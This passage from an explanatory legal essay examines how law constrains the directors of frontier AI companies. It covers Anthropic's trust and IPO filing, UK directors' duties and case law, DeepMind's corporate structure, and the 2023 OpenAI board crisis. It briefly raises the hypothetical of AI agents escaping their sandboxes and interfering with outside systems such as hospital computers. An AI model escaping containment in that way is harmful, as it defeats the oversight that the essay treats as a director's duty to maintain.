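The trust elects four of the seven directors, a narrow majority, and Sharma (2026) notes in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question* that one of those seats has additional approval requirements. The trust can lose its majority if a seat is empty. According to loops (2026), in *Anthropic's corporate structure*, the trust had filled only three of its four seats in early October, before the company went public. The board was therefore evenly split between the trust's directors and those chosen by other shareholders, and the charter let the chief executive, Dario Amodei, break a tie. The trust could have ended the split by filling the fourth seat.

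Electing directors does not give the trust control over them. A director it elects owes the same duties as any other Anthropic director, and must balance shareholders' interests too. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that the trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy, so they exert influence mainly by choosing directors and giving advice.

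The company's safety policy also gives the trust direct power over some risk reports. According to Sharma, the chief executive and another officer normally decide whether a risk assessment is adequate, but the board and the trust must both approve a report that relies heavily on the argument that Anthropic's models add little to the risk that other companies' models already create. Requiring the trust's approval makes sense here because Anthropic is likely to find that argument tempting whenever a competitor has released something similar.

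The trust can also lose a dispute with the founders. Before the company went public, loops found no charter clause that let other shareholders override the trust, and guessed that the trust agreement, then private, contained one. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concluded from the October filing that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. The employees are therefore an important check on the founders, though perhaps not a dependable one, since OpenAI's employees sided with their chief executive in November 2023 against the board that had fired him.

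The founders will probably lose their power eventually, because their special share disappears if, for 90 days, fewer than three of the seven remain in the company that holds it. The trust's share never expires. Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic from then on, but thinks the trust looks more like a body for good governance in general than one for AI safety.

Outside shareholders will find it much harder to enforce the trust's terms than to bring a balancing suit. Sharma reports that an investor or group must hold at least 10% of the relevant voting power for a year before suing and throughout the case. If the shares that count were worth $500 billion, the investor or group would need $50 billion of them, compared with $2 million for a balancing suit. The trustees, the company and the founders can also enforce the agreement, but if they all agreed to ignore it, an ordinary investor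 could not enforce it directly.

Anthropic warns investors in its filing that holders of the Class A shares on sale generally cannot affect votes or the election of directors, "regardless of how they vote", as Lichtenberg quotes it. It also warns of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". An investor could therefore hardly claim not to have known that the company might put safety before profit, or that its product might be extremely dangerous. The warnings do not release directors from their duties, but they are probably too general to serve as red flags in an oversight suit.

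Mowshowitz thinks the filing understates the danger. It mentions existential risk only briefly, and he says Anthropic plays down its willingness to bear real costs for safety. If he is right, Anthropic has weakened one benefit of disclosure, which is that shareholders who expect expensive delays have less reason to complain when they happen.

### Whether safety would survive a large loss

In *Anthropic's Safety Mission vs. Public-Company Pressure*, Frazier (2026) interviewed Roberto Tallarita, an assistant professor at Harvard Law School, about what would make a safety commitment last when it conflicts sharply with profit. Tallarita's earlier research gives reason to doubt that one would last. In *For Whom Corporate Leaders Bargain* (2021), he, Lucian Bebchuk and Kobi Kastiel examined more than a hundred sales of companies to private equity firms in states that let directors consider the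 interests of employees and other stakeholders. The directors bargained for shareholders, and often for executives and themselves, but obtained very little for anyone else.

Those directors were allowed to consider outsiders' interests, whereas a PBC's directors are required to. The difference may be small in practice, because the requirement is hard to enforce. The research is a weaker objection to Anthropic's trust, because shareholders presumably chose the directors in most of those companies. Anthropic explains the trust by citing a similar worry about directors' incentives, which it tries to address by having people with no money at stake choose directors.

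There is little evidence on whether that works. Fortune (2026), in an article on a paper by the Harvard scholars Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter, counts only three for-profit companies that have ever given a mission's guardians power to override investors: Ben & Jerry's, OpenAI and Anthropic. By Fortune's account, one of the three arrangements failed spectacularly and another has already broken down once. That is a poor record, but three companies are too few to tell us much about how a fourth design would work.

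Frazier, who directs a programme on AI law at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that the trust is "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals" who serve on it, and noted that the founders helped to select the first trustees. Gadinis (2026), a Berkeley Law professor, argues that Anthropic's mission "needs machinery". Frazier had also seen no explicit rule requiring managers to let the board decide whether to release a dangerous model. If managers do let the board decide, the outcome could depend on which directors the trust has chosen. The trustees own no shares, but the directors they elect may, and Delaware's statute does not treat share ownership alone as a conflict of interest.

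## Directors' duties in the United Kingdom

Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, and the directors of its UK company owe their duties under British law. That law is stricter than Delaware's in one important way, because a director can owe damages for carelessness, whereas a Delaware oversight claim requires bad faith. But shareholders rarely sue UK directors, and Alphabet ultimately owns all of DeepMind's UK company.

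### The duties in the Companies Act

The *Companies Act 2006* sets out seven general duties that directors owe to the company. As in Delaware, people injured by an AI model could not sue the directors for breaching those duties.

Under section 172, directors must act in the way they honestly think most likely to promote the company's success for the benefit of its members, meaning its shareholders. They must also have regard to matters including long-term consequences, the company's effect on the community and the environment, and its reputation for high standards of conduct, but they need not give these matters much weight. Directors who discuss a model's danger to the public, and honestly conclude that releasing it is still best for the company, have probably complied. A UK company can require more of its directors by adopting purposes other than its members' benefit, which section 172(2)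 then requires them to promote.

Section 173 requires directors to exercise independent judgment. According to the official note on *Section 173*, they may not subordinate their powers to the will of others. They may still follow an agreement that the company has properly made or act in a way that its constitution allows. This duty matters most when one person dominates the board or a parent company directs its decisions.

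Section 174 requires directors to exercise reasonable care, skill and diligence. Courts once expected no more skill than a director had, according to the official note on *Section 174*, so ignorance was a fairly good defence. The Act now requires at least the care that a reasonably diligent person would take with the knowledge and skill reasonably expected of someone in that role. A director who knows more than that must meet a higher standard.

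Suppose a retired diplomat and a machine-learning researcher are both directors of Elm, an invented UK company that trains frontier models. They read a report concluding that a new model could not help anyone make a pathogen. If the testers asked the model only ten questions, both directors should probably notice that this is weak evidence. If the testers used a method that specialists know to be unreliable, perhaps only the researcher is at fault for not noticing. In Delaware, the *Citigroup* decision declined to hold expert directors to a higher standard.

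The SolarWinds directors, who barely monitored cybersecurity, escaped liability because their failure was only careless. In the UK, the same carelessness would breach section 174 of the Act. The company's constitution could not protect them, because section 232 voids any provision that exempts directors from liability for negligence, but the company may buy them insurance.

### A director who finds the models too technical

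Elm's diplomat might argue in their defence that only engineers can understand the models. The leading case against that defence is *Re Barings (No 5)* (1998).

Barings, Britain's oldest investment bank, collapsed in February 1995 after Nick Leeson, a trader in Singapore, lost £827 million. He had appeared to earn a large share of the group's profits by exploiting price differences between markets, and Barings had sent about £300 million from London to fund his trading. The Dutch group ING bought the bank for £1, and the government asked a court to ban three Barings directors from managing companies.

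The judge, Jonathan Parker, held that directors have a continuing duty to acquire and maintain enough knowledge of the business to do their job. They may delegate work and trust the people who do it to a reasonable extent, but they must still supervise it. How much supervision they owe depends on the facts, including their role and their pay. University of Zurich's *Directors' Duties*, a teaching case study, lists the failings that he found:

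- Leeson controlled both the front office, which made the trades, and the back office, which processed them.
- Nobody made an objective assessment of his activities, despite unusually high reported profits.
- Nobody challenged or investigated his growing requests for money.

Parker banned the deputy chairman, Andrew Tuckey, for four years, Anthony Gamby for five, and Ronald Baker, who was responsible for Leeson's product, for six.

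A director who could not price a derivative could still have asked why the same trader ran the office that processed his trades. Elm's diplomat likewise needs to know roughly what the models can do and how they might cause a disaster, but does not need to follow the mathematics of training them. The diplomat should also ask whether the people who test the models are under pressure to meet a launch date.

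Directors can rely on specialists up to a point. Gupta, in *NEDs a reminder of your duties*, quotes a judge who did not think non-executive directors had to overrule specialists on the board, such as a finance director, or guarantee that the company would make no mistakes. The diplomat may therefore accept a plausible answer from Elm's head of safety, but she
 would run a much greater risk if she never asked. The law firm Mishcon de Reya describes a non-executive who was, in the judge's words, "blind as to what was actually happening" at his company. The judge banned him for abdicating his responsibility.

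Inactive directors can also owe very large sums. The Court of Appeal case *Lexi Holdings Plc v Luqman & Ors* (2009) concerned a property lender whose managing director, Shaid Luqman, had stolen £59.6 million from it. His sisters Zaurian and Monuza were directors and did nothing, though they knew he had convictions for dishonesty. The trial judge ruled that it was "no excuse" for a director to lack the knowledge that the job required. But he found that the sisters' inactivity had caused almost none of the loss, because their brother lied so well that he would have deflected any questions.

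The Court of Appeal disagreed. It said that, given what the sisters knew, they should have been wary of his explanations, and that he could not have satisfied them if they had done their duty. It held Zaurian liable for about £42 million and Monuza for about £37 million. It also quoted an earlier ruling that a board "must not permit one individual to dominate them".

*Lexi* could help a claimant prove causation after an AI disaster. Directors who never asked whether the company's AI agents were contained might argue that asking would have made no difference, because managers would have reassured them. The decision weakens that argument if the directors already had good reason to distrust such reassurance.

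### Why shareholders rarely sue

The claim against the Luqman sisters went ahead after Lexi had failed and gone into administration. A shareholder of a solvent company would find such a claim much harder to pursue, partly because a shareholder needs a court's permission to continue a derivative claim.

The judge first decides, usually on the claimant's papers alone, whether there is a prima facie case for permission to continue a derivative claim. If there is, a full hearing follows. The judge must refuse permission if a person trying to promote the company's success would not pursue the claim, and must consider the claimant's good faith and the views of shareholders with no personal interest in the matter. Evidence is also harder to obtain than in Delaware, because UK shareholders have no general right to inspect board minutes. Claimants who lose usually have to pay the other side's legal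 costs.

Shareholders can also ratify a director's negligence or breach of duty by resolution under section 239, *Ratification of acts of directors*. A court must then refuse permission for a derivative claim. The votes of the director and of shareholders connected to the director do not count, so a founder with most of the shares cannot normally vote to ratify their own conduct.

Section 1157 lets a court excuse a director from all or part of their liability if they acted honestly and reasonably and ought fairly to be excused. Judges have accepted that a director can be negligent and still have acted reasonably for this purpose. In *Re D'Jan of London* (1993), a director signed an insurance form without reading it, and a wrong answer on the form left the company without cover for a fire. The judge found him negligent but excused part of his liability, partly because he owned nearly all the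 shares and had mainly put his own money at risk. A director who left a safety report unread and endangered strangers would be unlikely to receive the same leniency.

### ClientEarth v Shell

A failed claim over climate change is probably the best guide to how a court would treat a claim over AI risk. In 2023 ClientEarth, an environmental law charity that owned 27 shares in Shell, brought a derivative claim against the company's eleven directors. ClientEarth's *Court fails to engage with key climate risk arguments* (2023) calls it the first such claim anywhere that sought to hold directors personally liable for mismanaging climate risk.

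Shell's directors had adopted a target of net zero emissions by 2050, but ClientEarth argued that their plan gave no realistic way of reaching it. Shell had no interim target for cutting the absolute emissions from customers' use of its products, which make up most of an oil company's emissions, and it was still investing in new oil and gas. A Dutch court had ordered the Shell group to cut its emissions by 45% by 2030. ClientEarth asked the court to declare that the directors had breached sections 172 and 174, and to order them to adopt a proper climate strategy and comply with the Dutch order, but it did not ask for damages.

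In *ClientEarth v Shell Plc* (2023), Mr Justice Trower dismissed ClientEarth's application at the first stage, once on the papers in May and again after a hearing in July. He accepted that climate change posed material and foreseeable risks to Shell, but found that ClientEarth had failed in several respects to show a prima facie case that the directors had breached their duties in responding to those risks.

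A breach of section 172 requires proof that the directors did not act in good faith, so an honest but unreasonable belief about the company's interests is not a breach. Irrationality can be evidence of bad faith but is not itself a breach. For section 174, ClientEarth had to show that the directors' approach fell outside the range of decisions reasonably open to them. To make its case easier to prove, ClientEarth argued that the directors owed more specific duties, such as a duty to give climate risk "appropriate weight". Trower J rejected these duties because Parliament had left directors to decide how much weight to give each consideration.

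Trower also wanted expert evidence. ClientEarth relied mainly on a witness statement from one of its own lawyers, who said that he had no expertise in climate science, macroeconomics or forecasting oil prices. The lawyer had collected other people's opinions, which Trower gave very little weight. There was also no universally accepted method by which Shell could reach its targets. ClientEarth had discussed only climate risk, and had not explained how the directors had gone so wrong in balancing it against everything else a company of Shell's size must consider.

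Trower also objected to the orders that ClientEarth wanted. An instruction to manage climate risk lawfully was too vague to enforce, and he saw no legitimate purpose in a declaration that changed nothing. He also inferred from ClientEarth's holding of 27 shares that its real motive was to advance its own policy agenda. A claimant who would not have sued without such a motive is not acting in good faith. The level of shareholder support also counted against the claim. About 80% of the votes cast in 2022 supported Shell's progress on its strategy, while the shareholders who backed the lawsuit held about 0.17% of the shares. The Court of Appeal refused permission to appeal on 14 November 2023, according to ClientEarth (2024).

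A shareholder who thought that Elm was training models recklessly would face most of the same problems. Experts on AI risk are available, but they disagree widely about how likely a catastrophe is, and no accepted method exists for measuring the chance that a company will lose control of a model. Trower counted similar uncertainty against the claimant. Unfortunately, the less anyone understands about a danger, the harder it is to prove that a board's response was unreasonable. An advocacy group that bought a few shares to sue would also have to explain its motives.

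The shareholder would have a stronger case if Elm's board had never discussed the danger. Trower pointed out that Shell's policies and targets were inconsistent with any suggestion that its directors had not considered climate risk. Elm's directors could not point to anything similar. An expert might also find it easier to testify that no competent board would ignore loss of control than that this board's plan was unreasonable. So UK and Delaware courts may treat the extreme cases alike, leaving an informed decision alone and being stricter with a board that never looked at the risk. They differ over a feeble effort, which can be negligence in the UK but is usually a defence in Delaware.

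### Claims and penalties that do not need a shareholder

If a company becomes insolvent, a liquidator or administrator takes control of its legal claims and can sue the former directors without the permission required for a derivative claim. In such a case in 2024, a court held former directors of the department store chain BHS jointly liable for £110 million, as Gatehouse Chambers' *BHS directors liable for trading misfeasance* reports. They had breached their duties by letting the company keep trading while its deficit grew. Law Gazette's *Rowley and Wright (the joint liquidators), BHS Group Ltd (in liquidation)* concludes from the case that directors cannot avoid responsibility simply by delegating or taking professional advice. How much weight the advice carries depends on what the advisers knew and what the directors had asked them to do.

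The government can also ask a court to ban someone from running companies for up to 15 years. It did so in *In re Barings plc (No 5)* under section 6 of the Company Directors Disqualification Act 1986, which requires a ban if a company becomes insolvent and a director's conduct makes him unfit. Section 8 lets the business secretary seek a ban in the public interest even if the company is solvent. The government does not have to prove that the director caused a loss, and the Court of Appeal held in *Barings* that it does not necessarily have to prove a breach of duty. Since 2015, courts have also had to consider harm that a director's conduct could have caused. A near miss at an AI company might therefore count against its directors, whereas a derivative suit in Delaware requires an actual loss to the company.

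Courts can ban directors for mishandling warnings. CMS's *Delegation or abdication?* (2005) describes a senior non-executive director who chaired the audit committee of Finelist, a formerly listed company. The court banned him for three years for failing to deal properly with serious allegations about financial irregularities and misconduct by the finance director. A UK director who received something like the OpenAI employees' emails about poor monitoring, and did not pursue the matter, might risk a similar ban.

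Directors can also face criminal liability under the Health and Safety at Work Act 1974. Section 3 requires employers to avoid exposing people outside the company to health or safety risks, as far as is reasonably practicable. Under section 37, if a company commits an offence under the Act with a director's consent or connivance, or because of a director's neglect, the director is also guilty and can go to prison for up to two years. Neglect can include failing to ask questions when the circumstances called for them, so a prosecutor need not prove that the director knew of the danger.

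An employer can commit an offence under section 3 of the Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974 even if nobody is hurt. In 1993 the Court of Appeal upheld the conviction of the Science Museum's trustees for exposing the public to a risk of legionella from a cooling system, without proof that anyone had inhaled the bacteria. On its wording, section 3 could cover an AI laboratory whose agents might escape and interfere with a hospital's computers. But Parliament wrote the Act with physical workplaces in mind, and no prosecutor seems to have used it against an AI developer. Prosecution would be harder still if a criminal had deliberately misused a model the company had released.

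Under Provision 29 of the UK Corporate Governance Code, a board should declare in the annual report whether the company's material controls were effective at the end of the year, and describe any that were not. These include financial, operational and compliance controls. The provision applies to financial years starting on or after 1 January 2026, so most of the first declarations will appear in 2027. A company may depart from the provision if it explains why.

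At an AI company, the directors would have to decide whether the sandboxes that contain its agents are a material control. If so, the directors would need evidence that the sandboxes work before they could responsibly make the declaration, and a later claimant could use it to show what they had considered. However, the Code applies to companies with a main London listing, such as BP. It does not cover Alphabet, which is listed in the United States, or DeepMind's UK company, which has no public shares.

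### Google DeepMind

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010 and sold it to Google in 2014. Google agreed in the deal to set up an ethics board, but it never published the members' names. The founders then spent years negotiating for more independence. In May 2021 the Wall Street Journal reported that they had proposed, among other ideas, a legal structure used by nonprofit groups, because they thought a single company should not control powerful AI. Google had ended the talks that spring. In 2023 it merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI research group, and put Hassabis in charge.

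DeepMind's directors must promote the company's success for the benefit of its members, which in practice means Alphabet. If DeepMind had been independent, it could have written a public purpose into its constitution, and section 172(2) of the Companies Act 2006 would then have required its directors to pursue that purpose.

Section 173 still bars the UK company's directors from simply obeying Google. If Google asked for an experiment that they believed would ruin the company, they would have to decide for themselves whether to run it. But under the UK's standard company constitution, shareholders can direct the board by special resolution. A sole shareholder can pass one whenever it likes, and can also replace the directors. Valsan explains in *Groups of Companies* that UK company law has no special rules for corporate groups. A parent does not take on directors' general duties merely because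 its subsidiary's board usually follows its instructions.

Several people could in theory act against the UK company's directors after a disaster:

| Who might act | Route | Main obstacle |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Alphabet, through the UK company | Ordinary claim for breach of duty | The directors probably did what Alphabet wanted |
| An Alphabet shareholder | Derivative claim on the subsidiary's behalf | Older rules that generally exclude mere carelessness |
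| A liquidator | Claim after insolvency | Alphabet would have to let the company fail |
| The business secretary | Disqualification | The result is a ban, and the government has to want one |
| A health and safety prosecutor | Section 37 | No precedent involving an AI model |

Alphabet has little reason to sue directors it can dismiss, and it can also forgive their breaches. Section 239 preserves shareholders' power to approve directors' conduct by unanimous consent, which a sole shareholder can give alone. The main limit is that shareholders cannot forgive a breach at the expense of creditors when the company is insolvent or close to it.

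Alphabet's shareholders are not members of the UK company, so they cannot use the Companies Act procedure. English courts recognise a "double derivative" claim, in which a parent's shareholder sues on behalf of its subsidiary, but Trower notes that common law rules govern it. Those rules generally bar claims over carelessness from which the directors gained nothing. An Alphabet shareholder would probably prefer to sue Alphabet's directors under Delaware law, which requires proof of bad faith.

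A claimant would also have to show that the UK company itself lost money. The company earns most of its income by doing research for other Alphabet companies, so if Google released a model from California and someone used it to kill people, the lawsuits and lost customers might mainly hurt Google. Google might also have made the decision to release the model, and the UK directors would then argue that they were not responsible for approving it.

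Outsiders can learn little about what those directors do. Large UK subsidiaries may have to publish a corporate governance statement and an account of how their directors had regard to the matters in section 172, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. A company can satisfy that requirement in very general terms. Legal scholars have paid more attention to companies that buy AI than to those that build it. *Directors' duties in the age of agentic Artificial Intelligence* (2026), for example, leaves out the directors of leading AI developers. It describes the duty to act in the company's best interests as flexible but "rarely enforced".

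A liquidator would be the most dangerous claimant for DeepMind's UK directors. If an experiment in London went wrong, victims won £50 billion in damages against the UK company, and Alphabet refused to pay, the company's liquidator could sue the directors for negligence. Alphabet could no longer forgive the directors at the creditors' expense. The victims would be among those creditors, so they would share in whatever the liquidator recovered. But the directors and their insurers would have only a tiny fraction of £50 billion, and Alphabet might well pay before liquidation to protect its reputation.

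## Whether a board can act: OpenAI in November 2023

On Friday 17 November 2023 the board of OpenAI's nonprofit dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. By the following Tuesday it had agreed to take him back, and three of the four directors who had voted to remove him were leaving. Shareholders usually sue directors for doing too little, whereas these directors took a drastic step that failed.

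To act on a danger, a board needs legal authority, information it can trust, and enough practical power to uphold its decisions. OpenAI's board had nearly complete legal authority, but it had poor information and turned out to have little practical power.

### A board that answered to nobody

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. In 2019 it moved most of its staff into a for-profit subsidiary, which could take investors' money but capped their returns. The nonprofit's board controlled the subsidiary. OpenAI said that the subsidiary's "primary fiduciary obligation" was to advance the aims of the OpenAI Charter, a statement of principles for developing artificial general intelligence (AGI), and that all investors and employees signed agreements accepting that obligation.

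The directors were therefore free to put the mission before profit, and no shareholder could replace them for doing so. A majority of them could add or remove board members, and the board was "answerable only to itself", according to *Non-profit motives*, an article written during the crisis. The independent directors held no shares in OpenAI.

Microsoft had committed about $13 billion to the subsidiary but had no seat on the board. GeekWire, which went through more than 200 documents from a later lawsuit, reported that the 2019 agreement let Microsoft veto "Major Decisions", including a merger, a dissolution or a change in the company's structure. The veto apparently did not cover the choice of chief executive.

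Loeber's *A Timeline of the OpenAI Board* records that three directors had left during 2023, leaving six. Altman, the company's president Greg Brockman and its chief scientist Ilya Sutskever were insiders. The independent directors were Adam D'Angelo, who ran the website Quora, the technology entrepreneur Tasha McCauley, and Helen Toner, a researcher at Georgetown University. Sutskever had been thinking about removing Altman for at least a year. He later testified that it had not been feasible until most of the board was "not obviously friendly with Sam" (*Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*). After the departures, he and the three independent directors held four of the six votes.

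### From dismissal to reinstatement

At the independent directors' request, Sutskever wrote a 52-page memo accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against one another. He sent it only to those three directors, in a disappearing email, because he believed Altman would find a way to stop the discussions if he heard about them.

On the evening of 16 November the four directors told Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, that she would be interim chief executive. At noon the next day they told Altman that he was being removed, and they published the news immediately. Murati had warned Microsoft 10 to 15 minutes earlier. In its public statement, OpenAI (2023) said that Altman had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board" and that this hindered the board in doing its job, but it gave no examples. Brockman, whom the directors had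 removed as chairman, resigned within hours, and several senior researchers followed.

Over the weekend, Microsoft's lawyers prepared a new subsidiary that could employ Altman and anyone who left with him. Microsoft estimated that taking on OpenAI's staff and matching their pay and the shares they were waiting to receive would cost roughly $25 billion, an average of about $32 million for each of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees. Meanwhile, the directors spoke to Anthropic about a merger that would put Anthropic in charge of OpenAI. Sutskever recalled that he was very unhappy about the idea and that the other directors were much more supportive. Anthropic raised practical obstacles and the talks ended quickly. Microsoft's veto might have blocked a merger anyway.

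Murati wanted Altman back. On Sunday the board replaced her with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video service Twitch, and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, announced that he was ready to hire Altman and his colleagues. On Monday more than 700 employees signed a letter threatening to join them at Microsoft unless the directors reinstated Altman and resigned. Sutskever, who had said he regretted his part in the dismissal, signed it too. According to *The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In*, even Shear threatened to resign unless the directors gave him evidence of wrongdoing.

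By Tuesday Altman was texting Microsoft's executives about who should sit on the next board. GeekWire's *‘Strong, strong no’* takes its title from the response of Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, to the candidacy of Diane Greene, who used to run Google's cloud business. Nadella testified that he objected to Greene and another candidate because of their ties to competitors. He also said that the board could have ignored his suggestions and that Altman had started the discussion. The economist Larry Summers joined the board even though Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, thought him too risky a choice. Bret Taylor became chair, and D'Angelo was the only member of the old board to stay. Microsoft also received a non-voting observer seat, as Altman and Taylor told staff in *Sam Altman returns as CEO, OpenAI has a new initial board*.

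### What the directors did not know

Much of the evidence about the old board's complaints became public only through Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. The evidence includes sworn testimony from most of the people involved, but Musk's lawyers chose many of the documents to support his case.

The best-known complaint concerns the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. OpenAI did not tell Toner or McCauley, who found out from screenshots on Twitter. McCauley called this "extremely concerning". Toner testified that she was not surprised, because she was used to the board being poorly informed. Shivon Zilis, another director at the time, said the board had "voiced extreme concern" about the lack of communication, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). Zilis has four children with Musk and works for one of his companies, so she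 is not a neutral witness, but her account matches the others. Altman replied that the release was only a "research preview" of existing technology and that the board had been discussing a chat product for months. He accepted that he probably had not emailed the directors about the launch itself.

Altman's answer does not explain why a large release could happen without the board's knowledge. But the directors had the authority to require notice of every release, and Toner herself thought the company's procedures for release decisions were inadequate. The directors complained, with some justice, that Altman kept things from them, but building a reporting system was their job as well as his, just as it had been the job of Blue Bell's board.

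A more serious allegation concerned GPT-4 Turbo, which OpenAI released in November 2023. Sutskever's memo accused Altman of lying to Murati about what a company lawyer, Jason Kwon, thought about sending the model through an internal safety review. If true, this was the kind of conduct a board supervising safety most needs to know about. But when OpenAI's lawyer questioned him in October 2025, Sutskever said he did not know whether the model had gone through the review or whether Altman had opposed it. Murati had told him the story and supplied the screenshots. He had not asked Kwon or several other people the memo named as witnesses. "It didn't occur to me," he said. He knew of no discussion among the directors about interviewing them. He still thought second-hand knowledge could be useful, but only as a reason to investigate further.

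Murati's testimony supports part of the memo. She said Altman told different people opposite things and was at times deceptive with her and others. She still wanted him to stay and had pressed the directors for a fuller justification. In recorded evidence described by The Mendocino Voice (2026), McCauley spoke of "repeated crisis events" and said the board had "real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us".

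Part-time directors who distrust their chief executive are in a hard position, because they can check on him mainly by asking people who work for him.

### The WilmerHale review

The new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate the dismissal. The firm interviewed dozens of people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. In March 2024 OpenAI published a summary of the findings, but not the report. Some of the findings favour the old board. WilmerHale concluded that the public statement of 17 November had accurately described the directors' decision and reasons, and that they had acted within their "broad discretion" to dismiss a chief executive. Taylor told reporters the review also found that the directors had acted in good faith, according to OODAloop's *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors* (2024).

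The review also criticised the directors for acting hastily, without giving important stakeholders notice, making a full inquiry or letting Altman answer their concerns. It found that they had not expected to destabilise the company. It also found that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal", which is weaker than finding that he had done nothing wrong. The review attributed the board's decision to a loss of trust, not to concerns about product safety, security or the pace of development.

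Taylor and Summers supervised the review, and both had joined the board as part of the deal that brought Altman back. That gave them an interest in the outcome, since a damning report would have called the deal into question. But Smith had warned Altman that Summers would decide his future and was unpredictable, so Microsoft at least did not think the result was decided in advance. Sutskever, when asked, said he had no reason to doubt the two men's independence. Without the report itself, outsiders cannot judge how well the evidence supports the summary.

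### What Musk v. Altman decided

Musk co-founded OpenAI and gave it $38 million. He sued in 2024, arguing that Altman and Brockman had betrayed the charity's purpose by turning it into a business. He alleged breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment, and accused Microsoft of aiding the breach, according to Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI ‘amateur city’ in Musk-Altman feud*. He wanted $150 billion for the nonprofit and the removal of Altman and Brockman.

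On 18 May 2026, after three weeks of testimony, a jury in Oakland took less than two hours to decide unanimously that Elon Musk had sued too late. The time limit was three years (Goldman, 2026, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*). The jury was only advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers agreed with it and dismissed the case. She remarked that she had always said she would accept the verdict (WMOT, 2026). The jurors answered only questions about timing, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss, calls verdict a calendar technicality* (2026). Musk announced that he would appeal.

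The verdict therefore did not decide any question of directors' duties, or establish whether Altman misled the board, whether the directors were right to dismiss him, or whether OpenAI had followed its mission. A win for Musk would also have done little to develop oversight law, because he was suing over the use of charitable assets, not a board's failure to supervise safety.

The jury heard one expert opinion on what nonprofit directors owe. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School whom Musk's side paid $1,500 an hour, said that directors' main tasks include choosing and evaluating the chief executive, and that they may dismiss one who is not advancing the mission. Musk's lawyer asked him to assume that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and had falsely told others that none was required. Schizer answered that a board could not accept such conduct even if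 the model proved safe. His view is stricter than the rule for derivative suits, which require a loss to the company. But he was describing customary practice, and his answer assumed facts that Musk had yet to prove. No court adopted his opinion.

### Overpowered or unprepared

The directors' defenders can say that the board did what OpenAI's structure was for when it removed a chief executive it believed was misleading it. Neither Microsoft nor the staff had any legal right to overrule the board, but it lost to them anyway. The dismissal had put a great deal of the employees' money at risk, and Microsoft could hire all of them. Some employees presumably also signed the letter because they admired Altman or feared for their jobs.

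In court, Nadella called the dismissal "amateur city". He was hardly impartial, since Microsoft was a defendant and had backed Altman. But Sutskever, who helped organise the dismissal, also called the process rushed and blamed the board's inexperience. The directors chose an interim chief executive who wanted her predecessor back, gave their largest investor no time to prepare, and expected much less resistance than they met. Sutskever had not expected employees to "feel strongly either way".

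Both accounts can be true. The disagreement is over whether a better-prepared dismissal would have lasted, and there is some reason to think it would have. Murati, Nadella and Shear, whose support the board most needed, all asked for reasons. According to the Financial Times' *The attempt to remove Sam Altman from OpenAI was ‘amateur city’*, Nadella agreed in court that a lack of candour would be grounds for firing a chief executive, but said the directors never gave him a specific answer. They could not easily have given him one, because they had not checked the memo's allegations.

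Preparation also carried a risk, because interviewing the people named in the memo would have made Altman more likely to hear about the plan, and the majority against him was fragile. That October, Toner had published an article that Sutskever remembered as critical of OpenAI and full of praise for Anthropic. Sutskever had discussed with Altman whether she should leave the board, and at one point supported the idea. If an ally of Altman's had replaced her, the board would have split evenly. This may explain why the directors kept their plan secret before the dismissal. It is a much weaker explanation for their silence afterwards, although they may have wanted to protect Murati, who had supplied most of the evidence.

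The evidence suggests that concerns about candour and management prompted the board's decision to remove Altman. WilmerHale found that the dispute was not about safety, and Shear wrote during the crisis that the board had not removed Altman over "any specific disagreement on safety". When Musk's lawyer asked Nadella why none of the people he suggested for the board had a safety background, Nadella replied that he had not thought safety was the problem. Describing the episode as a safety-minded board trying to stop a dangerous model goes well beyond this evidence.

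For a board that supervises dangerous technology, though, candour is partly a safety matter. Directors who cannot rely on what the chief executive tells them about a product launch have little reason to rely on what he tells them about a test for biological weapons risk. McCauley made a similar connection when she testified that the board's doubts about its oversight were growing just as the stakes for AI safety were about to rise.

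### Trying and prevailing

No court has ruled on whether the four directors met their duties. If Delaware's attorney general had sued them over the dismissal, a Caremark claim would almost certainly have failed, because they had heard a warning about the chief executive and responded with the strongest measure they had.

A claim of gross negligence would have been slightly stronger, because the directors never heard Altman's side and the disruption nearly destroyed the organisation. But they were better prepared than Trans Union's directors had been. They had discussed the matter among themselves and had 52 pages of evidence, though most of it was second-hand. The business judgment rule would probably have protected them.

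Doing nothing might have been legally riskier than acting. A director who seriously doubts that the chief executive is telling the truth cannot easily claim to rely on his reports in good faith. Directors in McCauley's position therefore have a legal reason to investigate or act, though the law does not help them succeed.

During the crisis, executives told the directors that OpenAI would be destroyed unless Altman returned, and that its destruction would be inconsistent with its mission. According to Sutskever, Toner replied that letting it be destroyed would be consistent with the mission. Her reading of the nonprofit's purpose is defensible, because the mission was for AGI to benefit humanity, not for OpenAI to survive. Sutskever could imagine extreme circumstances in which she would be right, but he was sure that the crisis was not one of them.

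The board could have closed OpenAI, but that would not have stopped the work. Most of the employees would have gone to Microsoft, which already supplied the computers they used, and carried on under directors who owed nothing to OpenAI's mission. Asked about the possible collapse of OpenAI, Nadella testified that the technology "all just doesn't disappear".

OpenAI's board now has somewhat more protection against a single powerful supplier because the company buys computing power from several providers, including Amazon. The 2025 agreements with two attorneys general also preserved the nonprofit's formal control. Employees can still leave, the most valuable of them with a great deal of money. Sutskever's stake was worth about $7 billion by May 2026, according to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026).

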